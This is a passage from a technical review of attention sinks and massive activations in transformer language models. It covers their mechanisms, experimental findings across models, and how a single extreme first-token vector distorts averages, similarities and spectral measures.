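The amplifier produces massive activations efficiently, but they can also form without it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model and 637 in a model with only attention blocks, where the value built up over several layers instead of in one step.

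### Rise, plateau and fall

Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The fourth adds the massive values to the residual stream, and the 62nd cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the values rise at the 14th and fall at the 70th and 72nd. The blocks in between typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same entries, so the massive values hardly change.

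The unusually large gains appear only in the blocks where the values rise or fall, so the first token's vector is ordinary at the start of the model and again near the end. Someone who examines only the final output could conclude that the model has no massive activations, even though they dominate the first token's vector in most layers.

The large size may also help the vector keep its direction during training. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated that a small change δ to a vector x changes its normalized copy by approximately δ⊥/r, where δ⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to x and r is the root mean square of x's entries. If x is a thousand times longer, a change of the same size turns it a thousandth as far. This makes the stability plausible but does not prove it, because the calculation assumes that training updates do not systematically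 grow with the vector.

### From a massive activation to an attention sink

The massive entries have fixed ratios, and normalization leaves the other entries close to zero, so it produces almost the same vector every time. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of tokens with massive activations were quite different before the amplifying block, but their cosine similarities approached 1 after it.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by its key matrix. Only a few of the vector's entries are above zero, so the key is a combination of the few matrix rows that correspond to them. Sun and colleagues found that such keys usually occupy only one or two of a head's 128 dimensions. The head's key at position 0 therefore barely depends on the text.

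A constant key becomes an attention sink only if the queries match it. The queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the constant key than to other tokens' keys only in heads with a sink. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the third layer of Llama-2-7B. In heads where the constant key lined up with the main direction of the query matrix, the queries of nearly all tokens had a positive score with it.

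A head also needs enough dimensions to keep this key apart from the others. Sun and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if some position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average. The share of heads with a sink, called the sink ratio, rose from 4.1% in a model with 8 dimensions per head to 46.0% in one with 128.

### Detecting position zero without a BOS token

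A model can recognize a BOS token by its fixed embedding, but many models form a sink at position 0 even without one. Peng and colleagues measured the share of heads that gave position 0 more than 0.3 of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 93.7% with the BOS token and 89.4% without it. The drop was confined to the first two layers, and from the third layer on the share was 95.4% in both cases. Omitting the BOS token therefore does not remove the sink from this model.

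In Mistral-7B, by contrast, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. Tokens beyond the first window cannot attend to the first token, so learning to detect position 0 would be of little use to the model.

The placement of the BOS token in training data can have the same effect. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained models of about 120 million parameters with ordinary causal attention. When the BOS token was at position 0 in every training sequence, removing it at test time cut the sink measure from 90.8% to 0.05%. A model trained without this constraint had a sink measure of about 65% with or without the token. The first model also became far worse at predicting text without the token, whereas Mistral became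 slightly better, so the two cases may have different causes.

Llama models must detect position 0 by some other means. Peng and colleagues point to averaging. The attention output at position 0 is one unmixed value vector, while later outputs average several different vectors that partly cancel out. In their simplified model, every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine α with a common direction. The expected squared length of the output c is then

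E‖c‖² = α² + (1 − α²)Σpⱼ²

where the pⱼ are the attention weights. At position 0 the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. With α = 0.5 and four equal weights, it is 0.44, which corresponds to a length of 0.66.

Measured attention outputs follow this trend, getting shorter at later positions, but length alone seems to be a poor way to detect the first token. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length of the attention output was 0.87 at position 0, 0.82 at position 1 and 0.59 at position 64. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average lengths at positions 0 and 1 were 1.04 and 1.03.

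Peng and colleagues also suggest that the unmixed output has a more consistent direction across inputs. Their simplified model implies the opposite, because averaging cancels what is particular to each token and leaves the common direction. In the example above, the cosine with the common direction is 0.5 for the single vector and about 0.76 for the average of four. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues ran sequences of random tokens through Llama-2-7B and found that early attention outputs varied most across inputs at position 0. Position 0 thus seems to stand out because its output is unaveraged. Its vectors become nearly identical across inputs only after the weights that follow redirect and amplify them, which takes two layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

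Two experiments on trained models provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues altered the mask in Llama-2-7B so that the token at position 10 could attend only to itself, and that token became a new sink. They then left the mask alone and exaggerated how the token's attention output o differed from an average μ, computed from random tokens, by replacing o with μ + λ(o − μ), where λ is greater than 1. This also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by λ did not. Both successful methods also worked in Llama-3-8B. In these models, then, a token can become a sink if its attention output looks as though it has not been averaged over many tokens, even if the token is not at position 0.

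### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings. Its attention heads also add a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how these two additions produce an attention sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters.

The attention score between two tokens includes the dot product of the query bias and the attended token's key. This term is the same for every attending token, so a token with a large value draws attention from all of them. The value is large at the first token because the first feed-forward block turns that token's position vector into a signal with three extreme entries, and the key matrices give those entries high weight in directions that match the query bias.

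To test each part, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the model while it processed 300 excerpts of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. The table lists the average attention from tokens in the second half of each excerpt to the first token.

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
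| Exchange the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Exchange the raw position signals instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Disconnect the keys from the three extreme entries | 0.367 |
| Disconnect the keys from three random entries | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the position signal after the feed-forward block has processed it, and hardly at all on which token is there. In the third row's test, the first token still attends only to itself, yet the sink almost vanishes. Attending only to itself is therefore not enough to create a sink in GPT-2, although it is in Llama.

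Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that attention sinks also form in models without query biases, in models without position vectors and in models without feed-forward blocks. An intervention that disables the sink in one model may therefore do nothing in another. Even in GPT-2, setting the query biases to zero leaves the sink with 45% of its original attention, so other parts of the model must contribute.

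### A place for unneeded attention

Different circuits lead to the same result, which suggests a common reason for it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the most widely discussed candidate. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Directing it to a token with a small value vector in effect switches the head off.

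Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In the example they plotted, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

If sinks serve as an off switch for attention heads, a model with a better switch should not need them. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding gates, which multiply a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. Gates that depended on the current activation vector, with a separate gate for each head or each entry of its output, reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to between 4.5% and 6.4%. Gates that had fixed values or depended only on position left it above 41%. Sinks therefore become unnecessary when the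 model can switch heads off according to context.

Experiments that change the training objective support the same conclusion. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained small models of about a million parameters to look up a value hidden in a sequence. When the models also had to predict every next token, they gave 31.6% of their attention to the first token on average. When they were trained only on the final answer, they gave it 4.9% and found the hidden value about equally often. Models seem to need a sink at positions where they must produce an output but have little useful to read. The 31.6% figure is uncertain, however, because it averages three training runs with results of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%.

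Another design gives each head an alternative to the first token by adding a learned number to the softmax calculation. This number competes with the real tokens for attention but contributes no value vector. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of this design in a long-context model. In some heads the added option absorbed most of the unneeded attention, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The final model design omitted the option.

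### A proof for one kind of task

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that softmax attention must form attention sinks to solve certain tasks. In the paper's task, a sequence starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token. The model must output the average of the vectors so far, excluding the BOS token, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

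The theorem applies to a model with a single attention layer. As the worst-case error approaches zero, attention on the BOS token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives noticeable attention to ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero. Its value matrix then has to map those tokens to nearly zero. But at the trigger, the model must use the values of similar tokens to compute the average, and it cannot recover information that the value matrix has erased.

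The result for deeper models is much weaker. It guarantees a sink in at least one layer and at one position other than the trigger, whereas a real language model has sinks throughout. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without any sink by using ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with 0 and does not force the weights to add up to 1. For this task, the requirement that the weights add up to 1 makes the sink necessary.

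In the proof's task, the BOS token is marked by a 1 in an entry that is 0 for every other token. It has no extreme values, and the proof does not involve massive activations. The task explains why a head might need a recognizable token to attend to, but a trained model could mark that token in many ways.

### Protection against over-mixing

Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing over many layers makes their vectors hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues propose that a sink benefits the model as a whole by slowing this mixing, because attention that goes to the first token does not go to the others.

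A small change to one token can change another token's vector after L layers by at most a constant times a sum over all paths between the two tokens, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If every head gives 0.9 of its attention to the attention sink, the contribution of a path between other tokens shrinks at least tenfold with each step from one token to another.

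Researchers tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the vectors of all tokens changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the BOS token. This fits the theory, but removing the BOS token also impairs Gemma models in general.

The theory predicts more sinks in larger models. Barbero and colleagues, using a stricter threshold of 0.8, found a sink in 46.0% of heads in LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73.5% in the 70B version and 78.3% in the 405B version. But larger models also have more heads that are not needed for a given text, so the unneeded-attention account can explain these figures too.

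The theory also predicts more sinks after training on longer texts, but the results conflict. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, sinks were almost absent after training on sequences of 128 tokens and became common as the length rose to 2,048. In Sun and colleagues' much larger models, increasing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When they excluded the first part of each sequence from the training loss, so the models learned only from predictions with a long preceding text, the ratio fell to 13.0% or less. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

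That fall may be partly an effect of the measurement. Sun and colleagues calculated every sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, a length at which these models had received no training signal. The models might still form sinks in the long texts they were trained for, so the experiment is weaker evidence against over-mixing than it first appears.

### Collapse of the first token's representation

Shi and colleagues argue that the massive activation, not softmax, causes attention sinks. In their account, it makes the first token's vector nearly the same for every input, and the resulting key attracts attention. In Qwen3-4B, they observed that sinks appear in the layers after the massive activation forms.

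The researchers also weakened the effect by zeroing some entries of the first token's vector before it entered each later attention block. With a tenth of the entries zeroed, the sink became less dominant and the average score on five benchmarks rose slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9. With all of them zeroed, the average fell to 37.9, but it was 62.2 when the model was trained further under that condition. A trained model thus depends heavily on this vector, but further training can largely make up for its loss.

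These experiments show that the vector's shape influences the sink, but they do not rule out softmax as a cause, because every model in the main experiments uses it. The timing is also a problem, because a sink is already visible in the layer where the massive activation forms, even though that layer's attention block runs before the feed-forward block that creates the activation. Shi and colleagues reply that the first token's vector must have become rigid earlier, but if so, the sink cannot begin with the massive activation.

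Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found a larger gap between sink formation and massive activation in Qwen3. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads put more than 0.3 of their attention on position 0. This happened at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40. The abrupt massive activation came at layer 6 in both groups, too late to explain the sinks that formed at layer 3.

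They did find that the broader shape of the activation vectors affects sinks, though the same kind of change can have different effects in different models. After a layer computed its attention, they altered only the singular values of its matrix of token vectors, which changes how the vectors spread without changing their mean or the directions along which they vary. Compared with random edits of the same size, this slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 and strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

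Li and colleagues link the vectors' geometry to softmax, whose weights add up to 1. Each later token therefore receives an average while the first token does not, and they argue that this difference starts the chain that ends in a sink. They tested two remedies in models with 152 million parameters. The first was sigmoid attention, whose weights need not add up to 1. The second kept softmax but normalized each head's output before combining the heads, so that averaging no longer made later outputs smaller. Both greatly reduced sinks. The second also lowered the average validation loss from 2.781 to 2.742 over four training runs, while the sigmoid model learned more slowly than the standard one.

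Both remedies remove the sink's use as an off switch along with its suggested origin, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the off-switch one. Sigmoid attention lets a head give little attention to every token, so the head no longer needs a sink. Normalizing each head's output rescales even a tiny output to a standard size, so attending to a token with a short value vector no longer turns the head off.

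The evidence favours a combined explanation. Training has a reason to create sinks because heads need a way to switch off under softmax, and the gating results support this most directly. The causal mask makes the first token easy to distinguish, and that token's massive activation provides a convenient constant key. Models therefore usually build a sink from a collapsed vector, but the early sinks in Qwen3 suggest that a model can build one without it.

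### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Sun and colleagues tested this by changing one feature at a time in their 7-billion-parameter models. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Version of the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with normalization before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
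| Additional normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Context-dependent gate for each entry of a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

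Massive activations are not necessary for attention sinks. Normalizing a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, which shrinks massive activations but leaves sinks almost as common. DynamicTanh squeezes each entry separately into a limited range, so a huge entry can no longer push the others towards zero, which is the usual way to make a constant key. A model with DynamicTanh nevertheless has more sinks than the standard version, and the first token still serves as the fixed point for attention.

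Extreme activations are not sufficient for widespread sinks either. The model trained without loss on early positions had a sink ratio of only 13.0%, although its largest activation was ten times the standard model's. The limits of measuring sinks on 64-token texts apply here too. Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small during training, tripled the largest activation but lowered the sink ratio.

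The figures don't include the variation across repeated training runs, so the small differences in sink ratio may be due to chance. The fall in the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Rizwan and colleagues also found, when comparing newer attention designs in small models, that the largest activation could shrink much more than attention to the first token. Adding a gate to softmax attention cut the average largest activation by 52%, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between training runs. In another design, most layers used linear attention, which stores the preceding text in a fixed-size memory. Letting each layer of that model select from the outputs of earlier layers, instead of receiving their sum, reduced the largest activation by 60%, while attention to the first token rose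 slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%.

Massive activations clearly fell in both comparisons, but the results for sinks vary too much to show that sinks stayed the same, so Rizwan and colleagues call the sink comparison inconclusive. Part of the 60% reduction follows from the design, because a weighted average of earlier outputs cannot exceed the largest of them. The models with linear attention never learned the lookup task, so their heads may have behaved differently from those of a model that had learned it.

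The gates in these models also stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686. Rizwan and colleagues contrast this with a 15-billion-parameter model by Qiu and colleagues, in which the gate averaged 0.116 and cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The largest activation in that model fell from 1,053 to 94. When Qiu and colleagues instead placed the gate directly after the value vectors, the largest activation fell almost as far, to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. This is stronger evidence than the small models provide that extreme activations and heavy attention to the first token can occur separately, and it shows that a gate's position can affect whether both mostly disappear.

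Researchers who want to exclude these artifacts therefore have to check for each one separately. In the DynamicTanh model, a rule that discards unusually long vectors might remove nothing, but 61% of the heads have a sink, so an attention map would still need correcting. In the model trained only on later positions, the attention maps would look comparatively normal, but a single vector could dominate an average over tokens.

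## Measurements across trained models: which positions are extreme

When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token first, as described earlier, all but 113 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B acquired a massive activation. There were 111 exceptions in Llama 2 13B, 300 of 128,256 tokens in Llama 3 8B, and 106 and 112 of 151,936 in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. Qwen2.5 had the most exceptions, with 2,477 of 152,064 tokens in the 7B version and 2,419 in the 14B version, or about 1.6% of the vocabulary in each.

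These counts weight rare and common tokens equally. Because the exceptions are mainly rare characters, far fewer than 1.6% of ordinary texts would begin with one. Nearly every text that a researcher runs through these models will therefore start with an extreme vector. The paper does not give a threshold for counting an activation as massive, so the figures measure how widespread the effect is but not how strong it is for a typical token.

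The extreme vectors also last through most of each model. In Qwen2.5 14B they appear in layer 5 of 48, and the layers that cancel them begin at layer 45. In Qwen3 14B they last from layer 7 to the final layer, layer 40.

### Models that depend on the BOS token

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* covers more model families and uses a numerical definition. A model has massive activations if the largest entry in its activation vectors exceeds 100 in absolute value and is at least 1,000 times the median. With the BOS token included, 17 of the 18 models meet this definition. The exception is OLMo-2-7B, which has no massive activations with or without the token, although the earlier OLMo-7B has them.

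Omitting the BOS token changes little in most of these models. Llama-2-7B still has massive activations, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text is 5.12 without the token and 5.13 with it. Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models lose their massive activations and predict much worse. Perplexity rises from 6.4 to 122.6 in Gemma-2-9B, from 8.1 to 57.1 in Gemma-2-2B, and from 6.4 to about 311 million in Gemma-7B. Gemma 3 models keep massive activations without the token, but much smaller ones. Their perplexity rises less, from 6.9 to 8.5 in the 4B version and from 5.5 to 14.4 in the 12B version.

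The survey plots these differences for a single short sentence. It also reports no massive activations for Gemma-7B and Gemma-2 without the BOS token in tests on 100 longer text samples, so the result does not seem to depend on that sentence.

Excluding only special tokens would fail when Llama is run without a BOS token, because an ordinary word then has the extreme vector. For Gemma-2, leaving out the BOS token removes the outlier but impairs the model, so it is safer to include the token when running the model and drop its vector afterwards.

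Gemma models also differ in where the values peak. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, the largest values keep growing through the layers instead of jumping to a plateau. The survey suggests this may come from the additional normalization after each block. In Gemma-7B with the BOS token, the largest values spike in the last layer. Some values in Gemma 3 exceed the maximum of float16, a common 16-bit number format that goes up to about 65,500, so running the model in that format can turn the extreme entries into infinities.

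Models differ in how much they rely on these values, which cannot be determined from the values' size alone. In the survey, setting them to zero in the layer where they first appeared raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.1 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B and from 10.9 to 109.7 in Falcon-7B, but only from 30.4 to 30.6 in GPT-2. The effect also varied within the Gemma-3 family, where perplexity rose from 6.9 to 172 in the 4B model but barely changed in the 12B model. Replacing the values with their averages, computed separately for position 0 and later positions, left perplexity almost unchanged in most models, which is good evidence that the values barely depend on the text.

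### Extreme vectors later in the sequence

Periods, line breaks and common words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of", can acquire extreme vectors later in a text. Dropping a fixed list of these tokens would miss some cases, because the survey also found massive activations on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B.

The same list would also remove ordinary vectors, because not every delimiter is extreme. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models. The large values occurred mainly on "Summer" and the first period.

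The share of delimiters among later outliers is easier to estimate from attention than from vector length. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) excluded position 0 in Qwen-1B and Pythia-410M and selected up to eight of the remaining positions that received the most attention. Delimiters such as periods, commas and line breaks made up 43% to 45% of the selected positions. This probably understates their share among strong sinks, because a position qualified if it received at least half as much attention as the strongest remaining one, so some selected positions may have received little attention in absolute terms.

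Separators between documents are a more predictable case. Researchers often join several texts into one sequence with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token between them. Kim and colleagues moved an EOS token to different places in the input of a Pythia-410M model and recorded how often it received more attention than any other eligible position. It received the most attention 93% of the time at the start of the sequence, and 88%, 91% and 95% of the time when placed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. With no EOS token in the sequence, position 0 received the most attention only 58% of the time. In this model, the identity of the token matters more than its place, so dropping position 0 would leave the separators in the sample. These results measure attention, and a token can be a strong attention sink without having an extreme vector.

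In GPT-2-XL, the vectors of padding tokens change in length across layers much as the BOS token's vector does. Both lengthen steeply in the first layers, stay long, and shrink again near the end. The vectors of ordinary tokens instead grow by about 4.5% per layer, becoming almost five times longer between layers 5 and 41. A likely reason for the similarity is that padding positions cannot attend to the text, so their vectors are as predictable as the first token's.

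Padding tokens can outnumber first tokens. If a batch contains one text of 20 tokens and one of 100, the software adds 80 padding tokens to the shorter text, while the batch has only two first tokens. A researcher who averages over the whole batch without removing the padding would include 82 unusual vectors among 200.

### Models with gates or learned sink terms

Gates on the attention output greatly reduce massive activations. Kim and colleagues compared matched pairs of models with and without gates. In Qwen-1B without gates, the largest activation was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. With gates, no activation at any position or layer exceeded 378. In Pythia-410M, gates reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 320 to 67.

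The gates also spread the length of the longest vectors over more entries. In Qwen-1B without gates, the longest vector in a layer has an average length of 11,855 and the largest entry averages 11,840, so one entry accounts for more than 99% of the squared length. With gates, the averages are 146 and 87, and the largest entry accounts for about a third of the squared length. Because these are maxima over all positions, they do not identify the token with the largest value in the gated model or show how it compares with ordinary tokens.

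Su and colleagues provide that comparison for 12 recent open-weight hybrid models with between 1.2 billion and 397 billion parameters. Most layers in these models use linear attention or a similar method, and the others use full attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones. Several of the models are from the Qwen3.5 family, whose full-attention layers have gates.

For each text, the study identified the token that received the most attention from later tokens, which was usually the first token. It compared the largest entry in that token's vector with the largest entries for two ordinary tokens near positions 8 and 64. Choosing the token by vector length would have been circular, because the longest vector is longer than the others by definition. Choosing by attention avoids this problem but could miss a token that has a long vector and receives little attention.

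The sink token had larger values than both ordinary tokens in all 12 models, but the differences were often modest. In the base version of Qwen3.5-35B, the sink token's largest entry averaged 19.7, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the ordinary tokens. In the 397B version, the averages were 23.8 for the sink token and 5.7 for both ordinary tokens. The gap was smallest in the base version of Kimi Linear, where the sink token averaged 37.6 and the ordinary tokens averaged 22.1 and 18.7.

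These averages come only from the linear layers between peaks. The values rise just before each full-attention layer, and in some models they fall back afterwards. In Qwen3.5-35B, the value just before a full-attention layer is typically 2.3 times the highest value earlier in the same run of linear layers. How extreme the first token appears therefore depends on which layer is measured.

How far the values fall between peaks depends on the number of full-attention layers. Su and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid. The sink token's largest entry averaged 33 or 34 between peaks with one full-attention layer in every 12 or every 6, and 304 with one in every 3. The token with the largest entry also changes from layer to layer more often in hybrids than in ordinary transformers, so the outlier token found in one layer may not be the right one to exclude in another.

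The Qwen3.5 results show that gates do not remove the pattern completely. When Su and colleagues added gates to the full-attention layer of a small hybrid, the peak before that layer became much lower but remained visible throughout training.

Learned sink terms, which give each head something to attend to besides the real tokens, have a less consistent effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that giving each head an additional learned key and value made massive activations much smaller in a retrained GPT-2. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the largest activation was 1,512 with the addition and 1,416 without it. Attention went to the learned key in layers 3 through 6, then returned to the BOS token. The result may not apply to learned sink terms without a value vector, like the one described in the previous section.

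### Mamba and an audio transformer

Mamba is a type of language model that has no attention and instead carries a running memory from one token to the next. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, rewrote a layer's output at position l as a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs:

y_l = Σⱼ A_lj xⱼ

The weights A_lj play a similar role to attention weights, but they can be negative and need not add up to 1. Each channel of the vector has its own set of weights. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, the researchers sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and counted those in which the first token's score exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels rose with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others. The formula alone does not explain this, because each weight includes a factor that shrinks as the two positions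 get further apart.

This measures influence, so it does not establish that the first token's vector is unusually long. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in a simplified Mamba model in which all channels share some parameters, later tokens' vectors almost always converge to the direction of the first token's vector or its exact opposite. If a trained model behaved this way, its vectors would look strongly anisotropic even with the first token excluded. The Falcon-Mamba experiment does not test this prediction, because it measured the weights and not the directions of the vectors.

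Bird-MAE, an audio transformer for birdsong, has an outlier that looks similar in pooled statistics but is unrelated to position. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* traces it to the first feed-forward block, which raises one of the 1,024 entries in each vector to about 2,200, while the others mostly stay between −10 and 10. At layer 14, the oversized entry ranged from 2,550 to 4,625 across 300,000 content-token vectors, so every vector in the sample was affected.

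The Bird-MAE outlier is an oversized entry in the activation vectors at every position, so dropping boundary positions would not help. If all the other entries lay between −10 and 10, any two of these vectors would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, whatever sounds they represented. The researchers noticed the problem when about 80% of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary was inactive from the start of training. They found the oversized entry by comparing a histogram of all activation entries with one from DINOv3, an image transformer without this problem. They solved the problem by collecting activations after the normalization that precedes the feed-forward block, because its learned rescaling almost removes the oversized entry. Comparing entries across positions distinguishes this outlier from a boundary artifact, which affects only a few positions.

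### Comparing the sizes

The table lists the main measurements with the baseline for each.

| Model | Affected positions | Size relative to baseline | Layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Position 0, some periods and line breaks | At least 1,000 times the median entry | 2 to 31 of 32 | Sun and colleagues; *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* |
| Gemma-2-2B | Only in texts with a BOS token | At least 1,000 times the median entry | Grows with depth | *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* |
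| Qwen-1B without gates | First token | 46 times the largest entry in the gated version | Peak at 8 | Kim and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B Base | Main sink, usually the first token | 10 to 12 times an ordinary token's largest entry | Average between peaks | Su and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Same | 4 times | Same | Su and colleagues |
| Kimi Linear Base | Same | 1.7 to 2 times | Same | Su and colleagues |
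| Nemotron-H-8B | Same | 12 to 15 times | Same | Su and colleagues |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | First token | Influence only, not size | Grows with depth | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Bird-MAE | All content tokens | Over 200 times most other entries | From the first layer on | OSU NLP Group |

The ratios for Llama and Qwen3.5 make the models look more different than they are, because a vector's largest entry is always well above its median. If the 4,096 entries of an ordinary vector followed a normal distribution, the largest would be nearly six times the median in absolute value. An activation 1,000 times the median would then be about 175 times an ordinary token's largest entry. That is still far above the 10 to 12 times in Qwen3.5-35B, but part of the remaining gap comes from averaging between peaks.

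The two-part definition can also give odd results. In the billion-parameter Llama model with the learned key and value, the median entry rose from 0.8 to 3.1. If the maximum and median come from the same layer, the ratio fell from about 1,800 to 490, so the model no longer meets the definition even though its largest value increased. The survey still classes it as having massive activations. Another version of the model, trained with a method that limits the spread of the weights, had a maximum of only 235 but meets the definition because its median was 0.2. Comparing vector lengths across positions is a more direct way to tell whether a few vectors will dominate an average.

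Activation sizes also change during training. In the ungated Pythia-410M, the average largest entry grew from 8.7 to 320 over 56 checkpoints. But when Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest activation fell by about half, to 1,848, although the share of heads with an attention sink rose to 63.3%. A vector-length cutoff that works for one checkpoint may therefore need adjusting for another of the same design.

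## What one extreme vector does to averages, similarities and spectra

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. The first token's activation vector has length 1,000, and the other 99 vectors each have length 10. All the vectors are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions are. Real token vectors overlap more, but this simplification makes the first token's contribution easy to see.

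The ratio of 100 to 1 is realistic. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the BOS token's vector in LLaMA3 8B is roughly 100 times as long as those of other tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports entries of 1,264 and 781 in the first token's vector in LLaMA2-13B, so that vector is at least 1,486 long. The median magnitude of entries in the same layer was 0.4. If ordinary entries are normally distributed around zero with that median magnitude, an ordinary vector is about 42 long, and the ratio is about 35.

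### Averages and similarities

The mean length in the example is (1,000 + 99 × 10)/100 = 19.9, almost twice the length of an ordinary token. The standard deviation is 98.5, or 495% of the mean, close to the 478.8% that Aparin and Gaintseva report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Squaring the lengths makes the imbalance much worse. The first token contributes 1,000,000 to the total squared length and the other 99 contribute 9,900, so the first token holds 99.0% of it. An autoencoder that reconstructs this token perfectly and outputs zeros for all the others would score 99.0% on reconstruction, whether the error is measured against the total squared length or the variance around the mean. If the first token were only 100 long, the mean length would be 10.9, which looks normal, but the token would still hold about half of the total squared length.

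If a second prompt has the same first-token vector but is otherwise unrelated, the mean vectors of the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 1,000,000/1,009,900 = 0.99. Excluding the first token from both means lowers the similarity to about 0.

| Statistic | All 100 tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 19.9 | 10 |
| Median length | 10 | 10 |
| Average cosine similarity between tokens | 0 | 0 |
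| Cosine similarity of two prompts' mean vectors | 0.99 | 0 |
| Largest share of squared singular values | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Matrix-based entropy, in nats | 0.10 | 4.60 |

The two usual measures of anisotropy give opposite results here. The activations appear to lie almost entirely along one direction when measured by the largest singular value's share, but appear to have no common direction when measured by average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the first token counts as only one vector among 100.

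Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, encountered the problem with mean vectors while comparing how models represent pairs of words. In the causal models, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones. The effect is stronger for short inputs. With the lengths used here, two unrelated three-token inputs would have a similarity of 0.9998. Cárdenas Piepereit solved the problem by leaving out position 0.

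In the same example, unequal prompt lengths can also strongly distort a steering vector. The first token contributes a vector of length 10 to a mean over 100 tokens and one of length 20 to a mean over 50 tokens. The other tokens mostly cancel out, so their combined contributions have lengths of only about 1.0 and 1.4. A steering vector computed by subtracting the 100-token mean from the 50-token mean would have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first token's vector.

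### Why the largest singular value must grow

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that an extreme vector forces one singular value to dominate. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors x₀, x₁ and so on. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- M = ‖x₀‖², the squared length of the first token's vector
- R = Σ‖xᵢ‖², the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors
- α = (1/R) Σ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀

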